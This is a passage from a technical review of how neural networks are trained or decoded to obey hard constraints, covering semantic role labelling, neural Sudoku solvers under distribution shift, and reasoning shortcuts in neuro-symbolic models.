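Li, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling*, turned the three rules into soft losses for fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa to predict the tags. They first trained it for 30 passes through the data without these losses, then for five more with them added. The baseline also had a second round of training, without the added losses. The input to both models included the annotators' labels for the verbs and their dictionary senses.

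The loss for unique roles combines two of the t-norms described earlier. If one word begins an A0 with probability a, and the likeliest other candidate does so with probability b, the penalty is

max(0, log a − log(1 − b))

With a at 0.8 and b at 0.7, this is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. Like the Łukasiewicz penalty, it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1 or less. The network can still produce a duplicate in that case, because it chooses among dozens of tags and A0 can be the likeliest for both words even with probabilities below one half.

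The table gives F1 and the percentage of verbs with a duplicated core role. All the violation rates are measured, since nothing enforces the role rules at test time.

| Training data | Losses added | F1, newspaper | Duplicates, newspaper | F1, Brown | Duplicates, Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 72.65 | 13.35 | 64.45 | 12.94 |
| 3% | All three | 73.36 | 7.46 | 64.97 | 5.47 |
| 100% | None | 87.85 | 1.71 | 78.64 | 3.36 |
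| 100% | Unique roles | 87.95 | 1.18 | 79.25 | 1.74 |
| 100% | Unique and dictionary roles | 88.07 | 0.89 | 79.42 | 1.00 |
| 100% | All three | 88.03 | 0.85 | 79.80 | 1.24 |

When trained on all the data, the baseline duplicated roles about twice as often in fiction as in the newspaper. Adding the three losses halved the newspaper rate and cut the fiction rate by 63%. The model still duplicated roles for 45 of 5,267 verbs in the newspaper and 10 of 804 in fiction, and the difference between those rates could be due to chance. The annotators' labels break the rule for about 0.3% of verbs, so the tuned model's rate was within a percentage point of theirs in both genres.

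This is the clearest evidence so far that a soft loss can keep working under distribution shift. It is also a fairer comparison than most of the driving comparisons, because Li and colleagues chose the loss weights on newspaper text, without using Brown. However, it covers only one modest shift and a rule that the network can mostly learn from examples.

The results at 3% of the data, about 1,100 sentences, are harder to interpret. The baseline's F1 was eight points lower in fiction than in the newspaper, but its violation rate was also slightly lower. The tuned model broke the rule less often in fiction (5.47%) than in the newspaper (7.46%). One possible reason is that verbs in the Brown test have fewer core arguments (1.76 on average against 1.88), which leaves fewer chances for a duplicate.

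The small tuned model also complied partly by leaving doubtful phrases unlabelled, since an unlabelled phrase can't duplicate a role. On Brown, its precision rose from 62.16 to 64.31, while its recall fell from 66.93 to 65.64. With the full training data, recall did not fall.

Li and colleagues suspect that networks learn constraints mostly by memorising them, so that compliance on new sentences depends on the amount of training data. The high violation rates with 3% of the training data fit this. But the benefit of the soft losses was larger on fiction than on newswire at both training sizes, and it should have been smaller if they had only taught the network which newspaper sentences to fix.

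### The other two rules

Li and colleagues couldn't measure dictionary violations on Brown or on the newspaper test set, because the public test data don't include the verb senses. On newspaper text set aside for development, the losses reduced the violation rate only from 6.19% to 5.82% with 3% of the training data, and from 3.23% to 2.99% with all of it. The annotators' labels broke the rule for 2.34% of verbs.

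Li and colleagues attribute the small effect to the rule's reliance on outside knowledge. The network can detect from the sentence that it has used A0 twice, but nothing in the sentence lists the roles that a verb allows. When they raised the weight of this loss, F1 fell sharply and violations barely changed, so they conclude that such rules need to be enforced at decoding.

Another possible reason is that the published formula penalises a word only for having both a high B probability and a high I probability for a forbidden role. A word never has both tags, so every possible labelling satisfies the formula as printed. If the network gives a forbidden role 0.95 for B and 0.02 for I, the formula uses the smaller number, and the penalty is close to zero. This may be a misprint for "either B or I", and the code may use the correct version. If it doesn't, the experiment provides little evidence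 about whether a soft loss can teach dictionary rules.

Partial overlaps were rare from the start. With 3% of the training data, the losses raised the number of overlapping pairs from 37 to 49 in the newspaper test and left it at six in Brown. With all the data, no model produced more than six on any set. Yet adding the overlap loss raised F1 on Brown by 0.38. Li and colleagues explain that the loss acts on the probabilities even when the final labels satisfy the constraint, and so widens the gap between the right label and the other labels.

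### Large drops in violations, small gains in F1

On the newspaper test, halving the duplicates came with a gain of only 0.18 points in F1, which is unsurprising because it involved 45 verbs out of more than five thousand. On Brown, the number of verbs with a duplicate fell from 27 to 10 and F1 rose by 1.16 points, or about 25 more correct arguments out of 2,177.

Even that gain is uncertain. The precision and recall printed for the Brown baseline, 79.38 and 78.92, give an F1 of 79.15, but the printed F1 is 78.64. If the F1 is misprinted, the gain is about 0.65 points. But a recall of 77.92 would give the printed F1 exactly, so a one-digit error in the recall is at least as likely, and it would leave the gain unchanged. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs on these data. On a larger dataset, they found that one model's F1 varied by a quarter of a point when only the random seed changed.

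*Semantic Role Labeling with Iterative Structure Refinement* has a similar result for a network that revises its labels in several passes.

In that 2019 work, the number of duplicates on English text similar to the training data fell from 301 to 142, while F1 rose only from 90.65 to 90.83. The annotators' labels contained 55 duplicates.

### Enforcing the rules while decoding

A decoder can also rule out duplicates altogether. *Deep Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2017) did this by adding A* search to a trained network. The decoder builds tag sequences from left to right and ranks each partial sequence by its log-probability so far plus the highest log-probability the remaining words could add if no rules applied. It repeatedly extends the top-ranked sequence and discards any extension that breaks a rule, such as one with a second A0. The first complete sequence to reach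 the top is the most probable one that follows the rules.

On newspaper text set aside for development, enforcing the role rules cut duplicates from 37 to 5 and raised F1 from 82.7 to 82.8. He et al. say the violations were eliminated but don't explain the remaining five. The search may have stopped early on a few sentences.

F1 barely changed, partly because the network already complied with the constraint almost as well as the annotators, whose labels contain 24 duplicates. Enforcing the constraint can also make correct labels wrong. In "Housing starts are expected to quicken a bit from August's pace", the network labelled two phrases A2. Correcting this changed the label of a phrase other than those two, because the combination of A0, A1 and A2 is more common in the training data.

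He and colleagues report no result for fiction with the role rules switched on, so their study doesn't measure how hard role constraints affect out-of-domain accuracy. Their final scores, 84.6 on the newspaper and 73.6 on Brown, come from a decoder that enforces only the formatting rule. That was the one constraint that had clearly helped during development, where it raised F1 from 81.5 to 82.7.

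Another of their experiments shows that enforcing one rule can increase violations of another. They penalised arguments that didn't match a phrase in an automatic parse of the sentence. F1 rose from 82.7 to 83.2, but duplicates, which violate the unique-role rule, rose from 37 to 113. With parse trees from human annotators, F1 reached 85.0 with 102 duplicates.

### Adjusting the network for each sentence

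Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, present a method between a soft loss and a constrained layer. It applies a penalty at test time, separately for each input:

1. Start from the trained weights W and predict as usual.
2. If the output satisfies the constraint, return it.
3. Otherwise, change the weights slightly so that this output becomes less probable, with a larger change for a worse violation, and with a pull back towards W.
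4. Predict again, and repeat until the output complies or the steps run out.

The next sentence starts again from W. In symbols, each round tries to lower

Ψ(x, ŷ, W′) · g(ŷ) + α‖W − W′‖

where W′ are the adjusted weights, Ψ is the network's score for its current output ŷ, g measures the violation and is zero for an admissible output, and α sets the strength of the pull. The method needs no correct answers, and g need not be differentiable, because it only scales the change. But the steps can run out before the output complies, so there is no guarantee.

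In role labelling, the constraint differed from the three above and required every argument to match a phrase in the sentence's parse tree. For "it is really like this", the network first marked "really like this" as A2, but the tree contains "like this" as a phrase, not "really like this". After seven rounds, the network correctly marked "like this" as A2 and "really" as an adjunct.

OntoNotes, which covers several genres, supplied both the training and test data. Before the method was applied, 9.82% of test examples violated the constraint. The method made 42.25% of those comply within ten rounds, and F1 on the whole test set rose from 84.40 to 85.63. A* search made 40.40% comply and reached an F1 of only 84.51. Allowing the method 30 rounds instead of ten raised the share that complied by 11 percentage points but nearly doubled the running time, from 288 to 556 minutes. Ordinary decoding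 took 109 minutes.

Lee and colleagues then trained a network only on the newswire part of OntoNotes and tested it on five other genres. They did the same with a parser, using the constraint that the output must form a valid tree. The table shows the percentage of outputs that violated the constraint before and after adjustment, and F1 on the outputs that violated it at first. The "after" percentages are calculated from the reported violation and success rates.

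| Test genre | Roles, violations | Roles, F1 | Parsing, violations | Parsing, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 26.9 → 12.4 | 39.7 → 52.4 | 19.3 → 0.2 | 56.4 → 59.0 |
| Broadcast news | 18.5 → 8.3 | 39.3 → 50.6 | 11.7 → 0.2 | 63.2 → 68.8 |
| Bible | 10.0 → 3.8 | 47.2 → 63.7 | 9.8 → 0.2 | 71.4 → 75.8 |
| Telephone conversation | 19.1 → 8.7 | 47.7 → 58.0 | 10.1 → 1.4 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
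| Weblogs | 20.3 → 11.4 | 47.6 → 57.4 | 17.6 → 0.8 | 62.0 → 63.2 |

The parser satisfied its constraint almost completely, but its F1 rose by less than six points on the affected sentences, compared with about ten points or more for the role labeller, which still broke its rule on up to an eighth of the examples. This is probably because the role constraint contained more information. It came from human-annotated parse trees, so it gave the network part of the answer, whereas requiring the output to be a tree doesn't identify the right tree. In the main role-labelling experiment, Lee and colleagues also applied the role constraint only to the 81% of examples with consistent parse information. A system in use would have to rely on an automatic parser, which, as the Brown scores show, also does worse in a new genre.

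On newswire, the starting violation rates were 18.1% for role labelling and 11.9% for parsing. Three of the five new genres had a lower rate than newswire in parsing, and the Bible had a lower rate in both tasks. On broadcast news, the parser's F1 ranged from 68.3 to 81.3 across subcategories, compared with 85.03 on newswire, while its violation rate was almost unchanged. A stable violation rate in a new domain therefore does not mean that accuracy is also stable.

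A small artificial task in the same paper shows the reverse problem, in which the network learned a rule in training but broke it on longer inputs. The network had to rewrite strings by replacing "az" with "aaa" and "bz" with "zb", so every correct output has three times as many a's as its input. It made no mistakes on its training strings, which had up to 20 letters. On strings of 21 to 24 letters, its outputs still consisted of "aaa" and "zb", but some had the wrong number of a's. Adjusting the weights made 65.2% of these failed outputs satisfy the rule and raised accuracy on them from 75.2% to 82.4%.

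### Language models since 2024

Researchers have since moved from these networks to large language models that write the labels as text. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to find the verbs in a sentence and mark their arguments, then tested it on newspaper text and on Brown. It used the CoNLL-2009 version of the task, which marks only the main word of each argument, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

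The fine-tuned model scored 89.07 on the newspaper text and 81.14 on Brown, narrowly beating the best earlier systems on both. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 2.17 and 3.01. The fine-tuned model still scored almost eight points lower on fiction, so scale has not removed the effect of the shift.

The system handles the dictionary rule through its prompt. For each verb, software looks up the PropBank entry and gives the model the permitted roles and their descriptions. The model then checks its own output and may revise it. In the published examples, these revisions restore a missing verb and repair malformed labels. On a Chinese test set, removing the role descriptions lowered F1 from 88.31 to 86.43, and removing the self-checks lowered it to 87.05. Neither step prevents the model from writing a forbidden role. The main results include no count of duplicated or forbidden roles for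 either the newspaper text or the fiction.

Other researchers have returned to enforcing the rules at decoding. *Promptly Predicting Structures* (2024) tests a version of the task in which a model answers questions such as who did something and what they did it to. The model answers each question separately, so it can give the same phrase for two of them, which the task forbids. Using an algorithm to select the highest-scoring combination of answers that follows the rules made the results more consistent and more accurate.

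That algorithm needs a reliable score for every candidate answer. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) points out that text generation alone can't guarantee a valid structure, and asks how best to get these scores from a language model. The choice of method matters more in an unfamiliar genre, where the model may be confidently wrong.

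## Sudoku with fewer clues than in training

Fiction differs from newswire in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a role labeller's mistakes. Sudoku allows a more controlled test. Every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, however many digits, or clues, are filled in at the start. Researchers can therefore train a network on puzzles with many clues and test it on puzzles with few.

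*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) trained networks on puzzles with 31 to 42 clues and tested them on puzzles with 17 to 34. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) used the same split and collected these results. A board counts as solved only if all 81 squares are right.

| System | Solved, 31–42 clues (%) | Solved, 17–34 clues (%) |
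|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent Transformer | 100 | 30.3 |
| IRED (Du and colleagues) | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN (Miyato and colleagues) | 100 | 89.5 |

All six look nearly perfect on familiar boards, and their scores on the harder ones range from 3% to 90%.

The number of clues is probably not the only difference between the two sets of boards. They come from different collections, and their ranges of clue counts overlap. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the harder set as 18,000 boards, 1,000 for each number of clues, so 4,000 of them have 31 to 34 clues. SATNet's score of 3.2% is 576 boards. Even if all 576 were among those 4,000, SATNet would have solved only 14% of the boards whose clue counts appeared in its training data.

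Fewer clues don't always make a puzzle harder, either. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), a network trained on randomly generated puzzles learned to solve this 17-to-34-clue collection faster than an ordinary set of puzzles from the data-science site Kaggle.

### Rules learned from solved boards

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version of MaxSAT, the type of problem the solver worked on when it corrected the Oxford predictions, that gradient descent can train. Each statement about the board, such as "the top-left square holds a 5", becomes a vector of length 1 that can point anywhere between "true" and "false". A matrix of learned numbers replaces the clauses. The layer rotates the vectors until they fit the matrix as well as possible, then converts them back into digits.

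Training compares those digits with the solution, square by square. The rule that a row can't contain two 5s isn't built into SATNet, which has to learn it from 9,000 solved boards. SATNet is therefore neither a soft loss nor a constrained layer in the sense used so far, because both start from written rules. Its collapse is evidence about rules learned from examples, and doesn't establish that a penalty for breaking known rules would fail in the same way.

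The 98.3% is Wang and colleagues' own result. Miyato and colleagues list the 3.2% without describing the run. Their scores for IRED match those in Du and colleagues' paper, so the 3.2% for SATNet probably comes from that paper too.

AKOrN also learns only from solved boards, but it works by repeated adjustment. Its basic units are oscillators, each a vector of length 1 that rotates. Those in clue squares start in a direction set by the digit, and those in blank squares start in random directions. At every step each oscillator xᵢ moves a little and returns to length 1:

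xᵢ ← normalise( xᵢ + γ [ Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ) ] )

Ωᵢ is oscillator i's own rotation, cᵢ is the pull of the input, and Jᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j attracts or repels oscillator i. Proj keeps only the part of the push that changes the oscillator's direction, and γ is the step size. After the last step, further layers compute the digits from the oscillators' states.

The network trained with 16 steps per board. Giving it more steps at test time raised its score on the harder boards from 17% to 52%. The remaining gain, to 89.5%, came from solving each board 4,096 times from different random starts and keeping one answer. Miyato and colleagues call this voting, but a majority vote didn't help. They kept the answer with the lowest energy:

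E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢᵀJᵢⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢᵀxᵢ

Energy is low when the oscillators point in the directions their learned connections push them. The energy formula contains no Sudoku rules, but low-energy boards were correct far more often than others. The 89.5% is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

### Why every wrong board breaks a rule or a clue

The table doesn't report violation rates, but in Sudoku they can be worked out from the scores. If a puzzle has only one solution, as published puzzles normally do, any wrong completed board must have changed a clue or broken a row, column or box rule.

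So AKOrN's violation rate on the harder boards is 10.5%, and SATNet's is 96.8%. Because every wrong Sudoku answer breaks a rule or contradicts a clue, a program can detect every wrong answer without knowing the right one, as long as it checks the clues as well as the rules and reads the clues correctly. In path-finding, by contrast, a network can return a valid route that isn't optimal.

### NeurASP receives the rules

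In *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023), the neural network only has to read the board. From a picture of it, the network gives each of the 81 squares a probability of being empty and a probability for each digit. A logic solver programmed with the rules of Sudoku then searches for the most probable reading that has a solution and fills in the empty squares.

The system can use the rules of Sudoku to correct the network's misreadings. After training on 15 pictures, the network read 15% of test boards without a mistake. Rejecting readings that put the same digit twice in a row, column or box raised this to 49%, and rejecting readings with no solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training pictures, the network read every board correctly and the system solved every board.

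That is the source of the 100% often quoted for NeurASP, which combines two different facts. Any board the solver returns obeys the rules by construction, whether there were 15 training pictures or 25. The experiment also measured whether the boards were the right ones, and with 15 pictures only 71% were.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the solver would receive the right digits on boards with fewer clues than in training, so that rate is unknown. Their pictures come from a puzzle generator, and they report no difference in clue numbers between training and test boards. On a 17-clue board, the solver would still find the solution to whatever digits it received.

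A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the soft losses of earlier sections. The network received the puzzle as text and had to fill in the board. After ordinary training on 63,000 boards, it solved 29.1% of test boards. When training instead raised the probability that its output obeyed the rules, as the semantic loss does, it solved 66.5%, with no rules applied at test time. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) reports that this training did not use the solutions. The network therefore learned more from written rules than from solved examples, but a third of its boards still broke a rule or a clue. The paper describes no shift in this experiment either.

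### The case for checking every answer

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, use these three systems to argue that a network's output should never be accepted as final on a problem like Sudoku. They limit the claim to problems with hard constraints that can be written down, where checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one and breaking a constraint has serious consequences.

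Their design has three parts. A network proposes a board. A checker tests it and, if it fails, reports where, for example that two squares in row 3 both hold a 5. The network can use this to try again. If it runs out of attempts, a conventional solver takes over. In its simplest form:

answer = the network's board, if it passes the check; otherwise the solver's board

Every answer goes through the checker or the solver before reaching the user, so the violation rate is zero by construction, however bad the network is.

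However, the checker printed in the paper tests the rows, columns and boxes but doesn't compare the board with the clues. A network that ignored the puzzle and returned the same valid grid every time would pass. The guarantee is of little use unless the checker also compares the clues, which would take almost no time.

The speed argument is also weaker than it looks. Kong and colleagues estimate that the network takes about 10 milliseconds to answer and that checking the answer takes under a microsecond, and they expect 89.5% of boards to take this "fast neural path". But AKOrN needed 4,096 runs per board to reach 89.5%. With one run, about half the boards would go to the solver. Tdoku, the solver they suggest, takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, which is over 200 times faster than the network. For a Sudoku already in digits, the solver alone is the better choice. The combined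 design makes more sense where exact solving is slow or the input is a picture.

Kong and colleagues also compare the 25 pictures that NeurASP needed with the 216,000 boards used for the recurrent relational network. These numbers are for different tasks, because the first network learned to read digits and the second learned to solve puzzles. Kong and colleagues accept this and reasonably reply that turning a reasoning task into a reading task is the advantage they have in mind. But they add that the relational network "still" collapses under the shift after all that data, which mixes up two experiments. The network that scored 28.6% had trained on boards with 31 to 42 clues. The one with 216,000 boards used the 17-to-34-clue collection, and Yang and colleagues give its accuracy as 96.6%, so more data with fewer clues helped a great deal.

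### Scale and messy constraints

Kong and colleagues think the strongest objection to their view is that a large enough network might learn to obey the constraints, since larger networks have outperformed hand-written rules in one field after another. They give three replies.

The first reply is that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, and specialised solvers such as AKOrN fell well short of full compliance. This reply weakens as models improve, and stronger models have appeared since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

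Their second argument is theoretical. They cite a proof that a trained model must give wrong answers on some inputs. The proof doesn't show how common those errors are, so it would be consistent with a network that failed on only one board in a billion.

The third argument, about computation, is the most convincing. Even if a huge network reached 99.99% accuracy, a check that takes a microsecond would catch the remaining errors, so there is little reason to spend computation on a network that imitates the check.

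Another objection is that real constraints are rarely as tidy as Sudoku's. Kong and colleagues answer this case by case. If only some rules are known, the system can enforce those and leave the rest to the network. In drug design, for example, it could enforce the rules for how atoms bond while a network estimates toxicity. If a rule is a preference, a program can calculate the exact penalty for breaking it. If no answer satisfies the rules, a solver can prove this, whereas a network would return its best guess. If checking is slow, faster checks can run first.

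These answers cover rules that are incomplete, flexible or contradictory, but not a rule that is stated exactly and is wrong for the new data. Not all the examples from other fields eliminate violations, either. For delivery routes with time windows, repeated correction cut the share of infeasible routes from 38.22% to 0.03%, which is excellent but doesn't guarantee that a route will be feasible.

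### Has a neural solver passed the test?

Kong and colleagues say their claim would be refuted if a purely neural system broke the rules on less than 1% of boards in a shifted benchmark fixed in advance. The system could not call a solver or checker when answering, or have an architecture that enforces the rules.

The closest attempt at the clue shift seems to be by Etcheverry and colleagues, from September 2026. Their network is a neural cellular automaton, a grid with one small unit per square. Each unit takes input only from itself and the eight squares around it, so information spreads across the board step by step. The units update at random moments, so two runs on the same puzzle can end differently.

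It solved 66.1% of the harder boards with one run of 256 steps. With 2,048 runs per board, keeping the answer with the highest average confidence across units, it solved 98.5%. Its violation rate was then 1.5%, a seventh of AKOrN's, and it has 160,000 parameters compared with AKOrN's 3 million. But 1.5% of 18,000 boards is 270 failures, and passing the test requires fewer than 180.

The refutation test therefore still stands, but narrowly, and two of Kong and colleagues' supporting claims hold up less well. They wrote that neural solvers show violation rates above 10% under this shift, but the best one no longer does. They also wrote that extra computation at test time can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can't do this with certainty, but in both AKOrN and the cellular automaton, selecting boards by a score the network itself computes raised accuracy by more than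 30 points.

Even a slightly better run might not settle the matter. The cellular automaton keeps the clues unchanged by design, and a strict reader could count that as enforcing part of the task. Etcheverry and colleagues also don't describe fixing the benchmark in advance. More importantly, Kong and colleagues argue that even at 99.9% accuracy, a user can't tell whether the board in front of them is right. A violation rate of 0.9% would refute their thesis as worded, but not this argument.

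Other recent solvers come close on easier terms, or reach 100% with help that the test forbids:

- The trial-and-error transformer solved 98.9% of three million Kaggle puzzles after training on generated ones. The source was different, but its accuracy on the two rose almost in parallel during training, so the shift was mild.
- A recursive network called PTRM solved 98.8% of a very hard collection, by Etcheverry and colleagues' account. They use that collection to test difficulty and don't present it as a shift.
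- *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports 100%. Its network learns the rules from 100 solved grids of every difficulty and passes them to an exact solver.
- Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, write the rules into the connections themselves, and their network does best with at most 20 blank squares.

CASPER, the layer that corrected rows, columns and boxes separately, faced only boards with 31 to 42 clues.

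### When the digits are misread

All the neural solvers in the first table received the clues as text, and the shift is much harder to handle when the puzzle is a picture. Etcheverry and colleagues trained another cellular automaton to turn a picture of a puzzle into a picture of its solution. It solved 87.8% of familiar boards but only 18.9% of boards from the harder collection, even when it ran for longer.

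A system like NeurASP would do better at solving the puzzle, but its guarantee applies only after its network has read the digits. Fewer clues mean fewer digits to misread, but also less evidence to expose a mistake. Each square shares a row, column or box with 20 others. On a board with 36 clues, about nine of those 20 show a digit that could clash with a misread one, compared with about four on a board with 17 clues.

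If the network misreads a clue, the resulting puzzle may have no solution, in which case the solver reports a contradiction and someone can look at the picture again. The puzzle may also have several solutions, and the solver may then return any of them. A 17-clue puzzle always has several solutions if the network reads one of its clues as a blank, because no 16-clue puzzle has only one.

The misread digits may also have exactly one solution that is wrong. Suppose a puzzle contains a single 4 and no 9, and the network reads the 4 as a 9. The misread puzzle is the original with 4 and 9 swapped, so it also has exactly one solution, which is the correct board with every 4 and 9 swapped. The solver finds this board at once. It obeys every rule and matches every clue as the network read it, but 18 of its squares are wrong.

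## Driving decisions and digit sums: rules obeyed with the wrong concepts

In the last Sudoku example, a network misread a single 4 as a 9, and the solver completed the board around the mistake. A network can also learn to misread everything of a certain kind, and its training may never correct it. This can happen when the network infers concepts, a fixed rule turns them into a label, and the training data include the correct labels but not the correct concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call the result a reasoning shortcut, in which the network fits the training labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts.

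### Pedestrians read as red lights

Suppose a network reports whether the light is red and whether a pedestrian is on the road, and a rule requires the car to stop if either is true. The network learns to report a red light whenever a pedestrian is on the road, and never reports a pedestrian. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

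| Scene | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, shortcut | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Red light and pedestrian | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

Under the ordinary rule, the shortcut gives the right decision in every possible scene, so more training data of the same kind can't reveal it. In an emergency, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. It still obeys its rule, because "no pedestrian, therefore go" applies the rule correctly to a false concept.

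Marconato and colleagues compare three methods. DeepProbLog is a constrained layer. It calculates the probability of a label y by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations c that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ_c u(y | c) · p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the network's probability for the combination c, given the picture x, and u is 1 if the rule turns c into y and 0 otherwise. The other two methods are soft losses: the semantic loss, which works with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which use degrees of truth. Of the three, only DeepProbLog guarantees that the output obeys the rule.

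All three methods penalise a network with the shortcut and a network with the correct concepts equally. For an image of a pedestrian at a green light, a network with the correct concepts might output 0.02 for a red light and 0.95 for a pedestrian, which makes the probability of stopping 1 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.951. A network with the shortcut outputs 0.95 for a red light and 0.02 for a pedestrian, which gives the same probability. The semantic loss uses this probability too, and the product version of "or" used in LTN gives 0.95 + 0.02 − 0.95 × 0.02, which is also 0.951.

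Shortcuts usually outnumber the intended solution. Three of the four scenes lead to "stop", and a network can classify each of them as any of the three without changing the decision. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to classify the scenes, only one of which is correct. Marconato and colleagues prove a general formula for the case where every combination of concepts appears in training and the network can map any combination to any other. The number of possible mappings is then the product of nⁿ over all labels, where n is the number of combinations that lead to each label.

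They also checked how often trained networks learn a shortcut. In one task, the network received three bits and had to predict whether the number of ones was odd, and the training data covered all eight combinations. They trained each of the three methods until they had 30 nearly perfect models, and all 90 models had learned a shortcut. In another task, the network had to add two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairings in the training data. When one network read both digits together, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic-loss models and 100% of the LTN models. The shortcuts disappeared when the network read each digit separately.

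### Even and odd digits

A network that reads the digits separately can still learn the wrong concepts if some pairings are missing from training. In the even-and-odd task, the network again adds two handwritten digits, but it trains on only 16 of the 100 pairings: 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9, each in both orders. An even digit never appears with an odd one.

Every even pairing in this list combines 0, 2 or 4 with 6 or 8. The network can therefore read 0, 2 and 4 as too high by some amount and 6 and 8 as too low by the same amount, and every sum will still be right. The amount can be anything from 0 to 5, since 6 would turn the 4 into a 10. The odd digits work the same way, with 1 and 3 going up and 5, 7 and 9 going down. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 readings that get every training sum right, and 35 of them are shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues count 49, but their count includes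 readings that would need a digit of 10 or −1.)

For example, a network can read 0, 2 and 4 as three higher than they are, 6 and 8 as three lower, and each odd digit as two away from its true value. It then reads every picture as a 3, a 5 or a 7, and gets every training sum right despite misreading every digit. DeepProbLog and LTN did learn to read the pictures using only three digits.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) repeats the task as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks known to have shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the sums and the digits. The test pictures show the same 16 pairings as the training pictures, so all these results are in-distribution.

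| Method | Sums, 2023 | Digits, 2023 | Sums, 2024 | Digits, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 94 | 6 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | not tested | not tested |
| LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 | 66 | 5 |

Scores for the sums differ a lot between the two studies, partly because Bortolotti and colleagues added a training term that encourages the network to use more of the ten digits. Scores for the digits are close to zero in both studies. A user who looked only at the sums would consider the semantic-loss model almost perfect.

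*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) states that shortcuts lead to poor out-of-distribution performance. This task would be a good test of that claim. rsbench includes 5,040 out-of-distribution pictures for the task, which works out to 60 for each of the 84 missing pairings. But neither the 2023 results nor the rsbench results for this task include a score on missing pairings.

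The likely accuracy on the new pairings can be calculated by assuming that the network reads each digit the same way every time and that the system adds the digits it has read, as DeepProbLog does. A network that reads every digit as a 3, a 5 or a 7 would get only 8 of the 84 pairings right (about 10%), such as 0+8, which it reads as 3+5. The most accurate of the 35 shortcuts would get 34 right (40%).

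The semantic-loss model differs because Marconato and colleagues gave it an extra network that predicts the sum. The loss encourages this sum to match the digits but doesn't force it to. All the training sums are 6, 10 or 12, so the extra network was never trained to output anything else. If it outputs only those three sums, it can get at most 7 of the 84 new pairings (8%) right, even if the digits are read perfectly. The exact layer and the soft loss would probably both fail almost completely on this task, but the extra network would be an additional source of failure for the soft loss.

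In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask when a set of rules leaves only one possible reading of the concepts. They assume that each concept has exactly one meaning and that no two concepts share a meaning. In their example, the readings of the digits 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. Eight readings fit these rules, including one that swaps 1 and 2. A simple check for shortcuts is whether any swap of two concepts still satisfies the rules. They prove that no swap does so in a task without shortcuts, but that this can also be true of a task with shortcuts.

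In the even-and-odd task, if no two digits may be read as the same digit, only two of the 36 readings remain. One is correct, and the other exchanges the even digits with the odd ones, so that 4 becomes 9 and 8 becomes 3. Getting from one to the other takes more than one swap, so the simple check would miss the incorrect reading. A complete check is possible, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

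### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam frames. For each frame, a network must decide which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The concepts are 21 facts about the scene, such as "green light", "road clear" and "obstacle in the left lane", and rules connect them to the actions. For example, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means the car must stop, and a car that must stop can't move forward. The dataset has 16,082 training frames and 4,572 test frames, with annotations for actions and concepts.

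Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog here, because they wanted guaranteed compliance in a task where mistakes are dangerous. Its F1 was 71.4 for the actions but 39.4 for the concepts. For some actions, it assigned the same combination of concepts to every relevant scene. The rules allow such errors; by the formula above, the number of ways to read the concepts and still get every action right has about 900 digits.

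The frames don't seem too hard to read, since DeepProbLog's concept score rose to 60.5 when the researchers also trained it on the annotated concepts. Its action score fell to 68.2, so someone choosing between the two models by their decisions would pick the one with the worse concepts. Faulty annotations may explain part of the drop, since many frames that allow a left turn are annotated as meeting none of the necessary conditions.

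All of these results are in-distribution. Bortolotti and colleagues consider BDD-OIA unsuitable for systematic tests under shift because nobody can control which scenes it contains.

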